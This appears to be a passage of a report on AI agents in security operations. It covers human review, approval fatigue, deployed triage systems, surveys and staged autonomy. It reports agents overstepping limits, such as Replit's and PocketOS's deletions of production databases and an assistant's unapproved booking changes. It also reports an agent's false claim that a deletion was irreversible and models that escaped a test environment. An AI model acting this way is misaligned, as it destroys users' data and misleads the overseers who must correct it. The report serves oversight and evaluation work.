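Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an analyst might approve the isolation of a healthy server (commission) or never open an alert that an agent wrongly dismissed (omission). In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked annotations labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

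Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a GPT-4 review that already listed, on average, 42% of the planted faults. They found a median of 50% of the faults either way. When they started from GPT-4's review, they mostly commented on the lines it had pointed to and found few of the other planted faults. When they were given a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted fault, they usually reported all of them. Starting from an automatic review saved no time.

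*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 36 people who worked with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes contained a silent defect, meaning one that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They had either run only generic checks or misread evidence of the defect. An agent's wrong dismissal of a security finding is also a silent defect.

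Machine advice can also reduce misses. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 24 people with a computer science background, but who were not professional analysts, could pick out intrusions in network traffic. They missed 41% of intrusions alone and 25% when working with GPT-4, which missed 50% by itself. In 14 cases participants corrected a wrong answer after good advice, in five they gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and in six they rejected good advice. Each person judged only two samples alone and then two with help, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

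In a companion test, Llama 2 flagged every phishing email, while the 34 people who consulted it missed about 6%. Missing a phishing email is the error that matters most here, but their precision was higher, at 77% against the model's 60%. Confident wording made the odds that they would follow the model's advice almost five times as high.

Evidence on professional analysts mostly concerns speed. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which analysts worked 22–26% faster with a language model, and a ten-month study of 45 analysts whose workload fell. SOC staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) worried more about over-reliance than about models inventing facts. As future work, the paper proposes an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts with and without a model's help. Until someone runs such an experiment, an organisation has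 to measure r on its own staff.

### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant. According to MIT Sloan's summary, combinations did best at creating content and at tasks where people outperform the AI on its own. If a person is a weaker judge than the AI, they will make some of its answers worse by changing them.

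The results from Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who helped a weak agent may hold back a strong one. But they covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most organisations had agents that could search logs. Their average also covers many kinds of task and error, whereas a security operations centre can limit which errors its reviewers can introduce. If analysts may only reopen alerts that the agent dismissed, they can add false alarms but can't raise the false negative rate. Letting them also close alerts that the agent escalated means they can dismiss attacks it had caught.

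### What an approval rate hides

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Neither figure shows how carefully users review the prompts, because careless users could approve a dangerous agent's proposals as often as careful users approve a safe agent's. In each row below, a reviewer approves 970 of 1,000 proposals.

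| Harmful proposals | What the reviewer does | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rejects every harmful one and nothing else | 0 |
| 200 | Rejects 15% of the harmful ones and nothing else | 170 |
| 200 | Rejects 3% of all proposals at random | 194 |

The rate also leaves out actions that didn't trigger a prompt. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

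A reviewer may approve nearly everything because the agent is good or because the reviewer is inattentive, and telling these apart requires planting proposals that deserve rejection. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses a model to judge each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

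The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so developers protecting their own systems may do better. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which it has since made the default for most users. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

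### Attacks that get past both

Suppose an agent misses 10% of attacks and a person reviews everything it dismisses. The share that gets past both is

agent's FNR × share of the agent's misses that the reviewer also misses

If an agent misses 10% of attacks and a human reviewer catches half of those, 5% of attacks still get through. But a reviewer who catches half of all attacks may not catch half of the ones the agent missed. If they catch only a fifth of those, 8% get through, and if they catch none, the figure stays at 10%.

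Anthropic's figures give the size of this overlap in one case. The automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. If a reviewer also caught 5% of the attacks that the agent in the example missed, about 9.5% of all attacks would still get through.

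The testers answered ordinary prompts without seeing the check's verdict, so automation bias can't explain the overlap. Some of it probably arose because the commands looked harmless. A reviewer who sees the verdict and a fluent explanation of why the alert is harmless may overlap with the agent even more.

### Planted cases with feedback

Most attempts to counter the rare-target effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of a picture they had not looked at. Adding a second searcher has had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and the only one that worked was bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they had been right, though this also raised false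 alarms.

Becker and colleagues refined that remedy with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 searches contained a T. Adding 50 searches with planted targets and feedback, either in one burst or scattered among the others, improved detection of the real targets. The effect was large by the usual standards of psychology, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Scattered planted targets worked about as well as a burst, and they can also be used to track a reviewer's performance over time. Airport scanners already project images of weapons into passengers' bags for training and monitoring.

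Later experiments in the series showed that planting targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. Eye tracking showed that people looked sooner at items resembling the planted targets but did not inspect more items. When there were two kinds of target, people improved mainly on the kind that Becker and colleagues planted more often. A SOC that plants only phishing cases therefore probably won't make its analysts better at spotting a stolen administrator account.

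The experiment also used many scattered targets, which raised the overall share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in an audit of 500 of Agent B's dismissals, a SOC would have to plant about 167 attacks, which at $20 a review would add about $3,300 to a $10,000 audit. Fewer might be enough, but this experiment doesn't show how many are needed. Rewards are another option. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although prevalence still had the stronger effect.

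### Judging before seeing the verdict

Psychologists call a step that interrupts automatic acceptance, such as having to record a verdict before seeing the machine's, a cognitive forcing function. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, but that three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on AI after having to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. The most helpful steps were often the most frustrating.

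Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an automatic code review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments. The person then has to do the whole investigation, which loses much of the time an agent saves. The method therefore suits a sample of cases better than a full queue.

A SOC auditing dismissed alerts could hide the agent's verdicts from reviewers by mixing in alerts that the agent escalated. This would add almost no work, because analysts have to read the escalated alerts anyway. It would also make attacks less rare in the sample. A mixture of 500 dismissed and 500 escalated alerts from Agent B would contain about 77 attacks, or nearly 8%. None of these experiments tested such a mixture, and it would help less if the attacks the agent missed looked different from the ones it caught.

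### Showing evidence against the verdict

*AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tried to make checking easier in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

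Eighty people each answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
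| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by another 8 points, but the 95% interval runs from a 20-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the benefit over a plain log is uncertain. Stating the consequence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests under each prompt.

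Even with the best prompt, reviewers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half the requests were unsafe. They would probably miss more at lower, more realistic rates because of the rare-target effect. This effect may partly explain why people rejected 45% of unsafe requests with the barest prompt in this test, while Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command in a whole session, rejected 13.6%.

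Many real approval prompts give less information than the ones in this test. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a command after seeing a prompt that did not explain how the command would affect the files.

### Fewer but weightier approvals

If reviewers tire, asking them less often should help. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

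| Who decided when to ask | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the agent asked about every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model screened the actions | 10 | 53.9% |
| The participants set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Giving people fewer prompts did not improve their decisions. Participants who could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never" chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who answered every prompt, yet they felt just as much in control. The screening model sent people only ten prompts, which included all seven overreaching actions, but they blocked no more of these actions than people who answered 18 prompts.

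This may not be a fair test of the remedy. Eighteen prompts are too few to produce the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50, and people might have welcomed several of the extra actions, such as buying $12 travel insurance. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) used a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue and reached the more limited conclusion that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered.

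Another way to ask less often is to have a person approve a whole plan instead of each command, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists among the ways to reduce fatigue. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently give plans more thought. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the design, and they can't see in it a harmful step that the agent adds later. Researchers could plant a dangerous step in some plans, as Anthropic did with single commands, to test whether the extra thought helps people catch more of the danger.

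## Deployed systems, incidents and surveys

Companies that run agents on live alerts rarely know which attacks the agents missed, so they publish what they can count, such as hours saved and false alarms avoided. Most of these figures come from vendors, and they almost never include a false negative rate.

### Triage systems

CLUE, Anthropic's in-house triage system, labels each alert as a false positive, a true positive, malicious or expected behaviour. Another part of the system answers analysts' questions by sending sub-agents to search the logs in parallel. An investigation takes three or four minutes and averages 25 tool calls. CLUE made about 27,000 tool calls in 30 days, which suggests roughly 1,100 investigations. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken people 1,870 hours, or about 1.7 hours per investigation.

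The drop in false positives noted earlier, from about one in three alerts to 7%, does not measure missed attacks. Suppose 3,000 alerts used to reach the analysts each month, 2,000 real and 1,000 false. Two very different agents could produce the 7% figure.

| | Real alerts passed on | False alarms passed on | False share of alerts passed on | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 2,000 | 1,000 | 33% | 0% |
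| Careful agent | 2,000 | 150 | 7% | 0% |
| Careless agent | 1,000 | 75 | 7% | 50% |

The careless agent misses half of the real alerts but reports the same improvement, and it looks more efficient because its queue is half as long. The difference would show up only in a review of the dismissed alerts.

Anthropic's team reviews CLUE's verdicts and tracks how often analysts disagree with them. But the team says accuracy is harder to quantify than speed, and it is still working out how often CLUE catches something analysts would have missed, and vice versa. It doesn't say how many dismissals it rereads or who decided which alerts were false. CLUE keeps a transcript of every investigation, so the team could look for known faults, for example by rereading dismissals that followed an empty search, the pattern behind many of the misses in ALERT-BENCH.

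CLUE may have reduced the number of attacks that Anthropic misses even if its own FNR is high. The team previously had no time to review low-confidence signals, so it missed any attacks among them, and an agent that catches half of those attacks is an improvement. For alerts that analysts used to read themselves, the agent has to do at least as well as they did.

Vendors report similar figures from their customers. *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an article from the vendor Exaforce in Help Net Security, describes the company's work for Invisible Technologies. It reports that the customer's average investigation time fell by 95% and that its staff saved more time each month than six full-time employees work. The article gives no error rate. Its one worked example is a false alarm, in which suspicious activity on a cloud account came from a workspace that employees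 shared. A customer can easily confirm that such an alert was correctly dismissed, because there is an innocent explanation to check.

Intezer, another vendor, comes closer to an audit of neglected alerts. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) presents Intezer's analysis of more than 25 million alerts from companies' live systems, under a headline stating that security teams miss 1% of real threats. If that is an FNR, it describes the existing practice of setting aside low-severity alerts, so it is a baseline for agents rather than a measure of an agent's performance. Intezer did the analysis itself, and any attack it failed to recognise would have counted as harmless, which would make the 1% too low.

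### Automatic containment

Microsoft Defender's attack disruption has more authority than CLUE. When it detects an attack in progress, it disables accounts or cuts off devices without waiting for approval. It relies on a collection of machine-learning models, including small language models, so its record applies only partly to agents that use one large model to reason through each case.

Microsoft says that it keeps its confidence in containment actions, which it defines as the precision of its detectors on live data, at 99% or higher. At that level, at most about one containment in 100 is wrong. Microsoft labels the results itself, using machine-learning outputs, signals from several products and expert judgement. The system also combines signals from several products to choose what to contain, so a misleading pattern could cause errors in both detection and labelling.

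The documentation gives no false negative rate (FNR). A system could contain 99 real attacks and one healthy account, let another 900 attacks continue, and still have a precision of 99%. However, an uncontained attack is less dangerous than a dismissed alert, because analysts may still see the alerts and respond.

Microsoft runs the same detectors on many customers' networks, so a single faulty one could disable accounts at all of them on the same day. It therefore tries new detectors in an audit mode before release and then introduces them gradually. This risk also gives Microsoft a reason to seek a precision as high as 99%, which would otherwise look far too strict beside the 2.4% threshold calculated earlier for isolating a laptop. That calculation leaves out the risk, and the two figures are not directly comparable because the 99% is an average and the 2.4% is a cut-off.

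News reports can make such figures harder to interpret. Cyber Security News puts the system's confidence threshold above 99.99%. This may refer to a detector's internal score, but a reader who took it for precision would expect one wrong containment in 10,000 instead of one in 100. The same report says the platform made successful encryption attacks 300% less likely, but a likelihood cannot fall by more than 100%.

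Microsoft illustrates its newer device isolation feature with an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to download more code. After two detection engines raised alerts, Defender took 102 seconds to decide to isolate the computer and another 26 to start and complete the isolation. By comparison, an alert waits 55 minutes on average before an analyst picks it up, according to *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey for the vendor Prophet Security (Kohgadai, 2026).

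Microsoft counts the 128 seconds from the first alert, not from the start of the attack. According to its timeline, the file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22, so malicious code may have been on the machine for up to 53 minutes before Defender reacted. Microsoft also chose which case to publish, so the example shows how quickly the system can act but not how often it acts correctly.

The isolation ends automatically after a set time, which limits the harm from a mistaken isolation that nobody notices. But the timer could also reconnect an infected computer before analysts have finished with it, so an organisation has to weigh both errors when setting it.

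Even a correct containment can cause trouble. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The organisation's analysts didn't realise that Defender had imposed the restrictions, mistook them for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership before somebody found the real cause. This containment would count as a success in a precision figure, because the intruder did have the password, but precision does not measure the disruption caused by the false emergency.

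*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes that incident and also shows that an attacker can deliberately trigger automatic containment to lock out legitimate users. Microsoft had no comment on the research, but told CSO Online that customers should leave the feature on and exclude particular users or devices where their operations require it. Microsoft's documentation, however, advises against exclusions because they weaken protection. Both pieces of advice have a basis, because an administrator's account that Defender can't disable is useful for reversing a mistaken lockout but is also the account an intruder would most like to steal.

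### Actions that were hard to undo

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data behind a customer's application. The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, said he had told the agent to make no changes. The agent reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin managed to restore the data. An organisation therefore can't rely on an agent's report of whether its action is reversible, and has to test recovery beforehand.

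The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded to a smaller case that ABC News had reported that August. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put the person back. ASD calls such behaviour specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

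The case shows that reversibility depends on permissions. The agent could not undo even a change as simple as removing a name from a list, though the gym's staff perhaps could have. A security agent would have the same problem if its account could disable users but not enable them again. The person harmed had never agreed to use the agent and might not have known whom to ask for a correction.

Software fixes can be hard to reverse on a much larger scale. In November 2026, outages hit several large organisations within a week. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story, lists a worldwide failure of Microsoft's email and office services on 11 November, a halt to US flights on 13 November, delays at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and failures at Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November.

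Only the NSA's outage has a public connection to AI, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patches for a flaw found with AI the month before. The flaw was in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Clayton said that some systems were not coming back as expected after upgrades. The NSA referred to scheduled routine maintenance, and Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* reports that Clayton told Congress about "routine upgrades". These descriptions could all be true of the same work, but they differ on how urgent it was.

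No official account says that an AI agent installed the patches, so the outage is not evidence about the reliability of agents. It does show how AI can make both patching and waiting riskier. When AI finds flaws quickly, organisations have to install more fixes in less time, and each fix can break something. Waiting is dangerous too. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports Microsoft's figures on two serious PHP flaws from that autumn. Researchers had a working exploit for one of them within about a day of its disclosure, and nearly two weeks later about 29 million internet-facing services were still vulnerable. In the formula for when to act, C_D, the damage that prompt action prevents, and C_F, the damage that acting wrongly causes, were both large.

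Microsoft's own outage shows a different risk, that a defective fix can seem sound for months. Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that the company ruled out AI and agents as the cause. It blamed a failure during a server upgrade, which it traced to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer. If an organisation watches a patch for a week and then counts it as a success, it could give an agent credit for a change that fails later. By then, other changes may depend on the patch, and removing it may take longer.

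Incidents like these show what can go wrong, but not how often. Nobody publishes the number of databases agents have used without damaging them, and companies have good reasons not to disclose failures that outsiders can't see. If one agent caused a single publicised disaster in 10,000 actions and another caused one in 10 million, the news reports would look the same.

The public record also over-represents errors that cause a noticeable change. People noticed such a change in every case above, but they rarely complain about a wrongly dismissed alert. If an intrusion comes to light months later, investigators may never learn that an agent closed the first alert. The lack of well-known triage failures is therefore weak evidence that agents triage well.

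### How much autonomy organisations report

Surveys can reach organisations that would never publish an incident. The most detailed figures on autonomy come from a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that the research firm ViB ran for Prophet Security. Prophet Security sells AI for SOCs, and Kohgadai is its director of product marketing. Forty percent of the respondents use AI in their SOC, so the results for users come from about 100 people.

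Of these users, 57% require a person to review every verdict before the alert closes. The questions about action gave the following results:

| What the AI may do | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Triage only, with read-only access | 13% |
| Recommend actions that a person carries out | 44% |
| Carry out low-risk actions automatically | 30% |
| Carry out low-risk and medium-risk actions automatically | 13% |
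| Act without any supervision | 0% |

With about 100 answers, the 95% interval is 47% to 66% for the 57% figure and 22% to 40% for the 30% figure. These intervals account only for chance, not for the possibility that people who answer a vendor's survey differ from those who ignore it.

Users in the survey also reported how often the AI's verdicts matched an experienced analyst's. Thirty percent put agreement at 90% or more, 44% at 70–89%, and 22% at 50–69%. High agreement can be as misleading as high accuracy, since Agent A, which dismissed every alert, would agree with a perfect analyst 99% of the time. Many of the answers may also be impressions, since only 40% of users have senior analysts check a sample and only 32% test the AI on labelled data or simulated attacks. Another method, relying on the vendor's accuracy figures, is used by 19%, and users could choose more than one.

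Other surveys report quite different levels of autonomy. Darktrace, another security vendor, surveyed more than 1,500 professionals and found that 14% let AI take some remediation actions independently, while 70% require human approval. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 536 practitioners and, separately, 57 senior leaders. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 7% of practitioners whose organisations use AI describe it as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. This survey isn't independent of the industry either, because the security company Backslash sponsored it and Bromiley works at Prophet Security.

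Some of the difference comes from what the surveys asked. Automatically blocking a known malicious address would count as a low-risk action in Prophet Security's survey, but few people would call a system fully autonomous because of it. Answers also vary with the respondent's role. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives believed their AI had high autonomy, compared with 14% of all respondents. In the SANS survey, half of the leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. An organisation that wants to know how much its agents do unattended should therefore check their permissions and logs.

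Estimates of how many organisations use AI in security vary because surveys differ in what they count as use. An analyst who occasionally pastes a log entry into a chatbot may count as a user in one survey and not in another. Prophet Security's figure is 40%. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* gives 79%, from a different SANS survey, but only 36% of those SOCs had built AI into a defined workflow. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports that 39% of respondents to a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI had AI in full production, but gives no sample size.

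Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* cites an engineering team at a large online platform that abandoned unconstrained autonomy for a design that limits what its agents can do. The team presented its working detection agents at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. In Prophet Security's survey, 46% of the teams that had built their own AI tools had since dropped or replaced them, or never put them into use. Such teams have little reason to publish error rates, so published results probably come disproportionately from projects that went well.

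### Neglected alerts and reported failures

Surveys also suggest that without agents, alerts often go uninvestigated, though estimates of how often vary widely. Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026) presents results from a survey of 649 practitioners in North America that the Ponemon Institute conducted for Crogl, a vendor of security agents.

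| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Alerts that nobody investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohgadai | Prophet Security | 250 | 28% |
| ITPro on Dropzone AI | Dropzone AI | Not given | 55% |
| Crogl | Crogl | 649 | 63% |

All three sponsors sell products that investigate alerts, so they benefit from a high figure. Respondents may also have defined an investigation differently, some counting a glance at the alert's title and others only a full search of the logs. The only finding common to all the figures is that a substantial share of alerts is not properly investigated.

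In Prophet Security's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert their team had ignored or never investigated later turned out to involve a risk of data exposure, downtime or business disruption. For 34%, this had happened at least three times in twelve months. These figures include only the misses that were discovered, so the true figures are probably higher. They support the case for having an imperfect agent read alerts that would otherwise go uninvestigated, but they don't show that the same agent should close alerts that analysts now investigate.

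The SANS survey is the best of these sources on failures. It found that 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025. The main complaints were false alarms, trouble recognising new kinds of threat, and confident wrong answers. Active use of AI rose from 50% to 78% of organisations over the same year, so the rise in reported shortcomings may reflect heavier use more than worse tools, which is how SANS instructor Dave Shackleford interprets it.

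Bromiley also reports how often AI guidance had led teams in the wrong direction during the past year:

| Times misled in twelve months | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1–5 | 23% |
| 6–10 | 20% |
| 11–20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |

These counts have no denominator, so they don't give an error rate. Twenty bad recommendations would be a 40% error rate among 50 and 0.04% among 50,000. The teams that answered "never" may have the best tools, use them least or check them least carefully. Practitioners can also report only the errors they noticed.

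The same survey helps to explain why deployed systems so rarely come with an FNR. Practitioners most often judge their AI by the time and money it saves (45%) and by the reduction in false alarms (41%). Only 37% track precision, 25% track recall and 17% formally track the false-positive rate. About half learn from post-incident reviews, which can uncover a missed attack only after it has caused a damaging incident. Running the AI alongside a conventional system and comparing their results, as 41% do, is more useful because a disagreement can expose a missed attack before it does any damage, although the comparison can't reveal attacks that both systems miss.

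A team that wants to measure recall may also see too few attacks to do so quickly. The median organisation in Prophet Security's survey receives about 100 alerts a day. If 1% of those were real attacks, it would take about ten months to collect the 299 attacks needed to show a false-negative rate below 1%, even if the test had no misses.

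## The staged path from reviewed proposals to unattended action

In the surveys, most organisations that use AI in their SOC still have a person approve or carry out the agent's recommendations. Government security agencies advise them to extend autonomy in steps. The agencies discuss the order of these steps at length but say very little about how much evidence an agent needs before it moves to the next one.

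### Official guidance

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend graduated autonomy, in which an agent's independence grows in increments, and continuous evaluation to decide when to widen its scope or take autonomy back. They advise organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The people who design or operate the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records.

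The agencies also acknowledge a weakness in this plan. They say reliable validation can be nearly impossible because current evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. An organisation therefore needs evidence from its own live cases as well as from benchmarks.

They add that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out most security agents, because even an agent that only reads logs handles sensitive data. In a statement that July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated lower-risk work as a starting point, with autonomy to increase only as confidence and assurance mature. It was responding to a test in which OpenAI's models, with their usual safeguards switched off, left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI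 researchers use.

The Directorate's separate guidance on cyber defence, also from May, makes two recommendations that conflict when applied to containment. It would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", but it also calls for a person to approve "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop is narrow and reversible, but it changes the laptop's state. Almost everything an agent can do beyond reading and recommending changes the state of something, so a strict reading of the second recommendation would leave hardly any autonomous actions.

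The Australian Signals Directorate's examples support a looser reading. They include AI that runs several response playbooks (prepared sequences of steps) at machine speed, while people oversee high-impact decisions and review containment proposals in uncertain cases. For recovery, the Directorate asks for approval only of destructive or irreversible changes. On this reading, a person approves a class of actions beforehand and the agent acts within it.

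The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, applies the same idea to human staff. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) tells organisations to designate users who may perform "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an attack. Testing matters as much as approval because a manager can approve a containment step that nobody has tried to reverse.

None of these documents gives a numerical threshold, whether a maximum error rate, a number of test cases or a length of trial. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice in August 2026 to first work out how much autonomy a system needs, and was still developing formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The right limit depends on base rates and costs, so one number for everybody would make little sense, but the agencies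 could have told each organisation to set its own in advance. Without a set limit, an organisation may have "confidence" in a system only because nobody has noticed a failure.

Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an agent's decisions. But the number of cases reviewed is a better guide than the length of the review. An agent that isolates 16 laptops a month would isolate 48 in 90 days and 96 in 180. Even if none of those isolations were wrong, 90 days of results would show only that the share of wrong ones is below about 6%, and 180 days that it is below about 3%.

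### A test of reversibility

The Australian guidance makes autonomy depend on reversibility but does not explain how to judge it. An organisation can ask five questions about each action:

1. Can somebody undo it, without relying on a copy that the agent could also destroy?
2. How long does that take, compared with how quickly the harm grows?
3. Who can do it, and will that person be available at three in the morning?
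4. What happens if the agent makes the same mistake hundreds of times?
5. Does undoing the action also undo its consequences?

| Action | How to undo it | How fast and by whom | At large scale | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | Reopen it | Seconds, by any analyst who suspects a mistake | Analysts must reread every alert | Everything the intruder did in the meantime |
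| Quarantining an email | Release the stored copy before it expires | Minutes, by a mail administrator | Manageable if the mail system allows bulk release | A late message and perhaps a missed deadline |
| Isolating a laptop | Reconnect it | Minutes, by an analyst, if the laptop can still receive the command | The help desk may need days | Lost working time |
| Disabling an administrator | Enable the account again | Minutes, but only by another administrator | Nobody may be left who can do it | Interrupted maintenance or a slower response to an attack |
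| Deleting data | Restore a backup, if one survives | Hours or days, by specialists | Restoration may take weeks | Lost changes since the backup, and lost evidence |

Closing an alert passes the first three questions more easily than any other action in the table but fails the last one badly, because an attack whose alert was wrongly closed continues until somebody reopens it. A team that ranks actions only by how easily it can reverse them will therefore let the agent close alerts before it allows any other action, although the cost rule requires the strongest evidence for closing alerts.

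A backup makes deletion reversible only if the agent's account can't access the backup. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at PocketOS, a software company, that encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. According to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

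Reversible actions can also become serious when an agent takes many of them. If the help desk needs ten minutes to check and release a laptop, it can deal with three wrongly isolated laptops in half an hour, but 600 would take 100 working hours. Keeping actions reversible therefore also requires a limit on how many the agent can take.

Organisations can sometimes replace an action with a more reversible one. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* suggests letting an agent disable unused firewall rules instead of deleting them. Quarantining email instead of deleting it works the same way, provided the quarantine lasts long enough for someone to notice a mistake.

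The claim that an action will have little impact also needs evidence. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, wants research into ways of proving that "low risk" actions really are low risk. One example is using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. An agent could then safely close an unused route. Without that proof, a route that seems unused might serve a customer who connects once a quarter, and several weeks of harmless trials would not reveal the problem.

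### Five stages for one action class

*Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026) is a framework that the email security company Sublime uses to evaluate its models and agents. It treats autonomy as something a customer grants on evidence, not as a product feature. At first, every action needs approval. The agent then moves to review after the fact, then to continuous evaluation with fewer restrictions, and finally to autonomous operation. The framework also calls for proof from the customer's own environment. Replay and shadow mode can supply much of that proof before the agent's proposals influence anyone.

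The stages below apply to each action class separately. An agent may close duplicate phishing reports unattended while it is still in shadow mode for laptop isolation.

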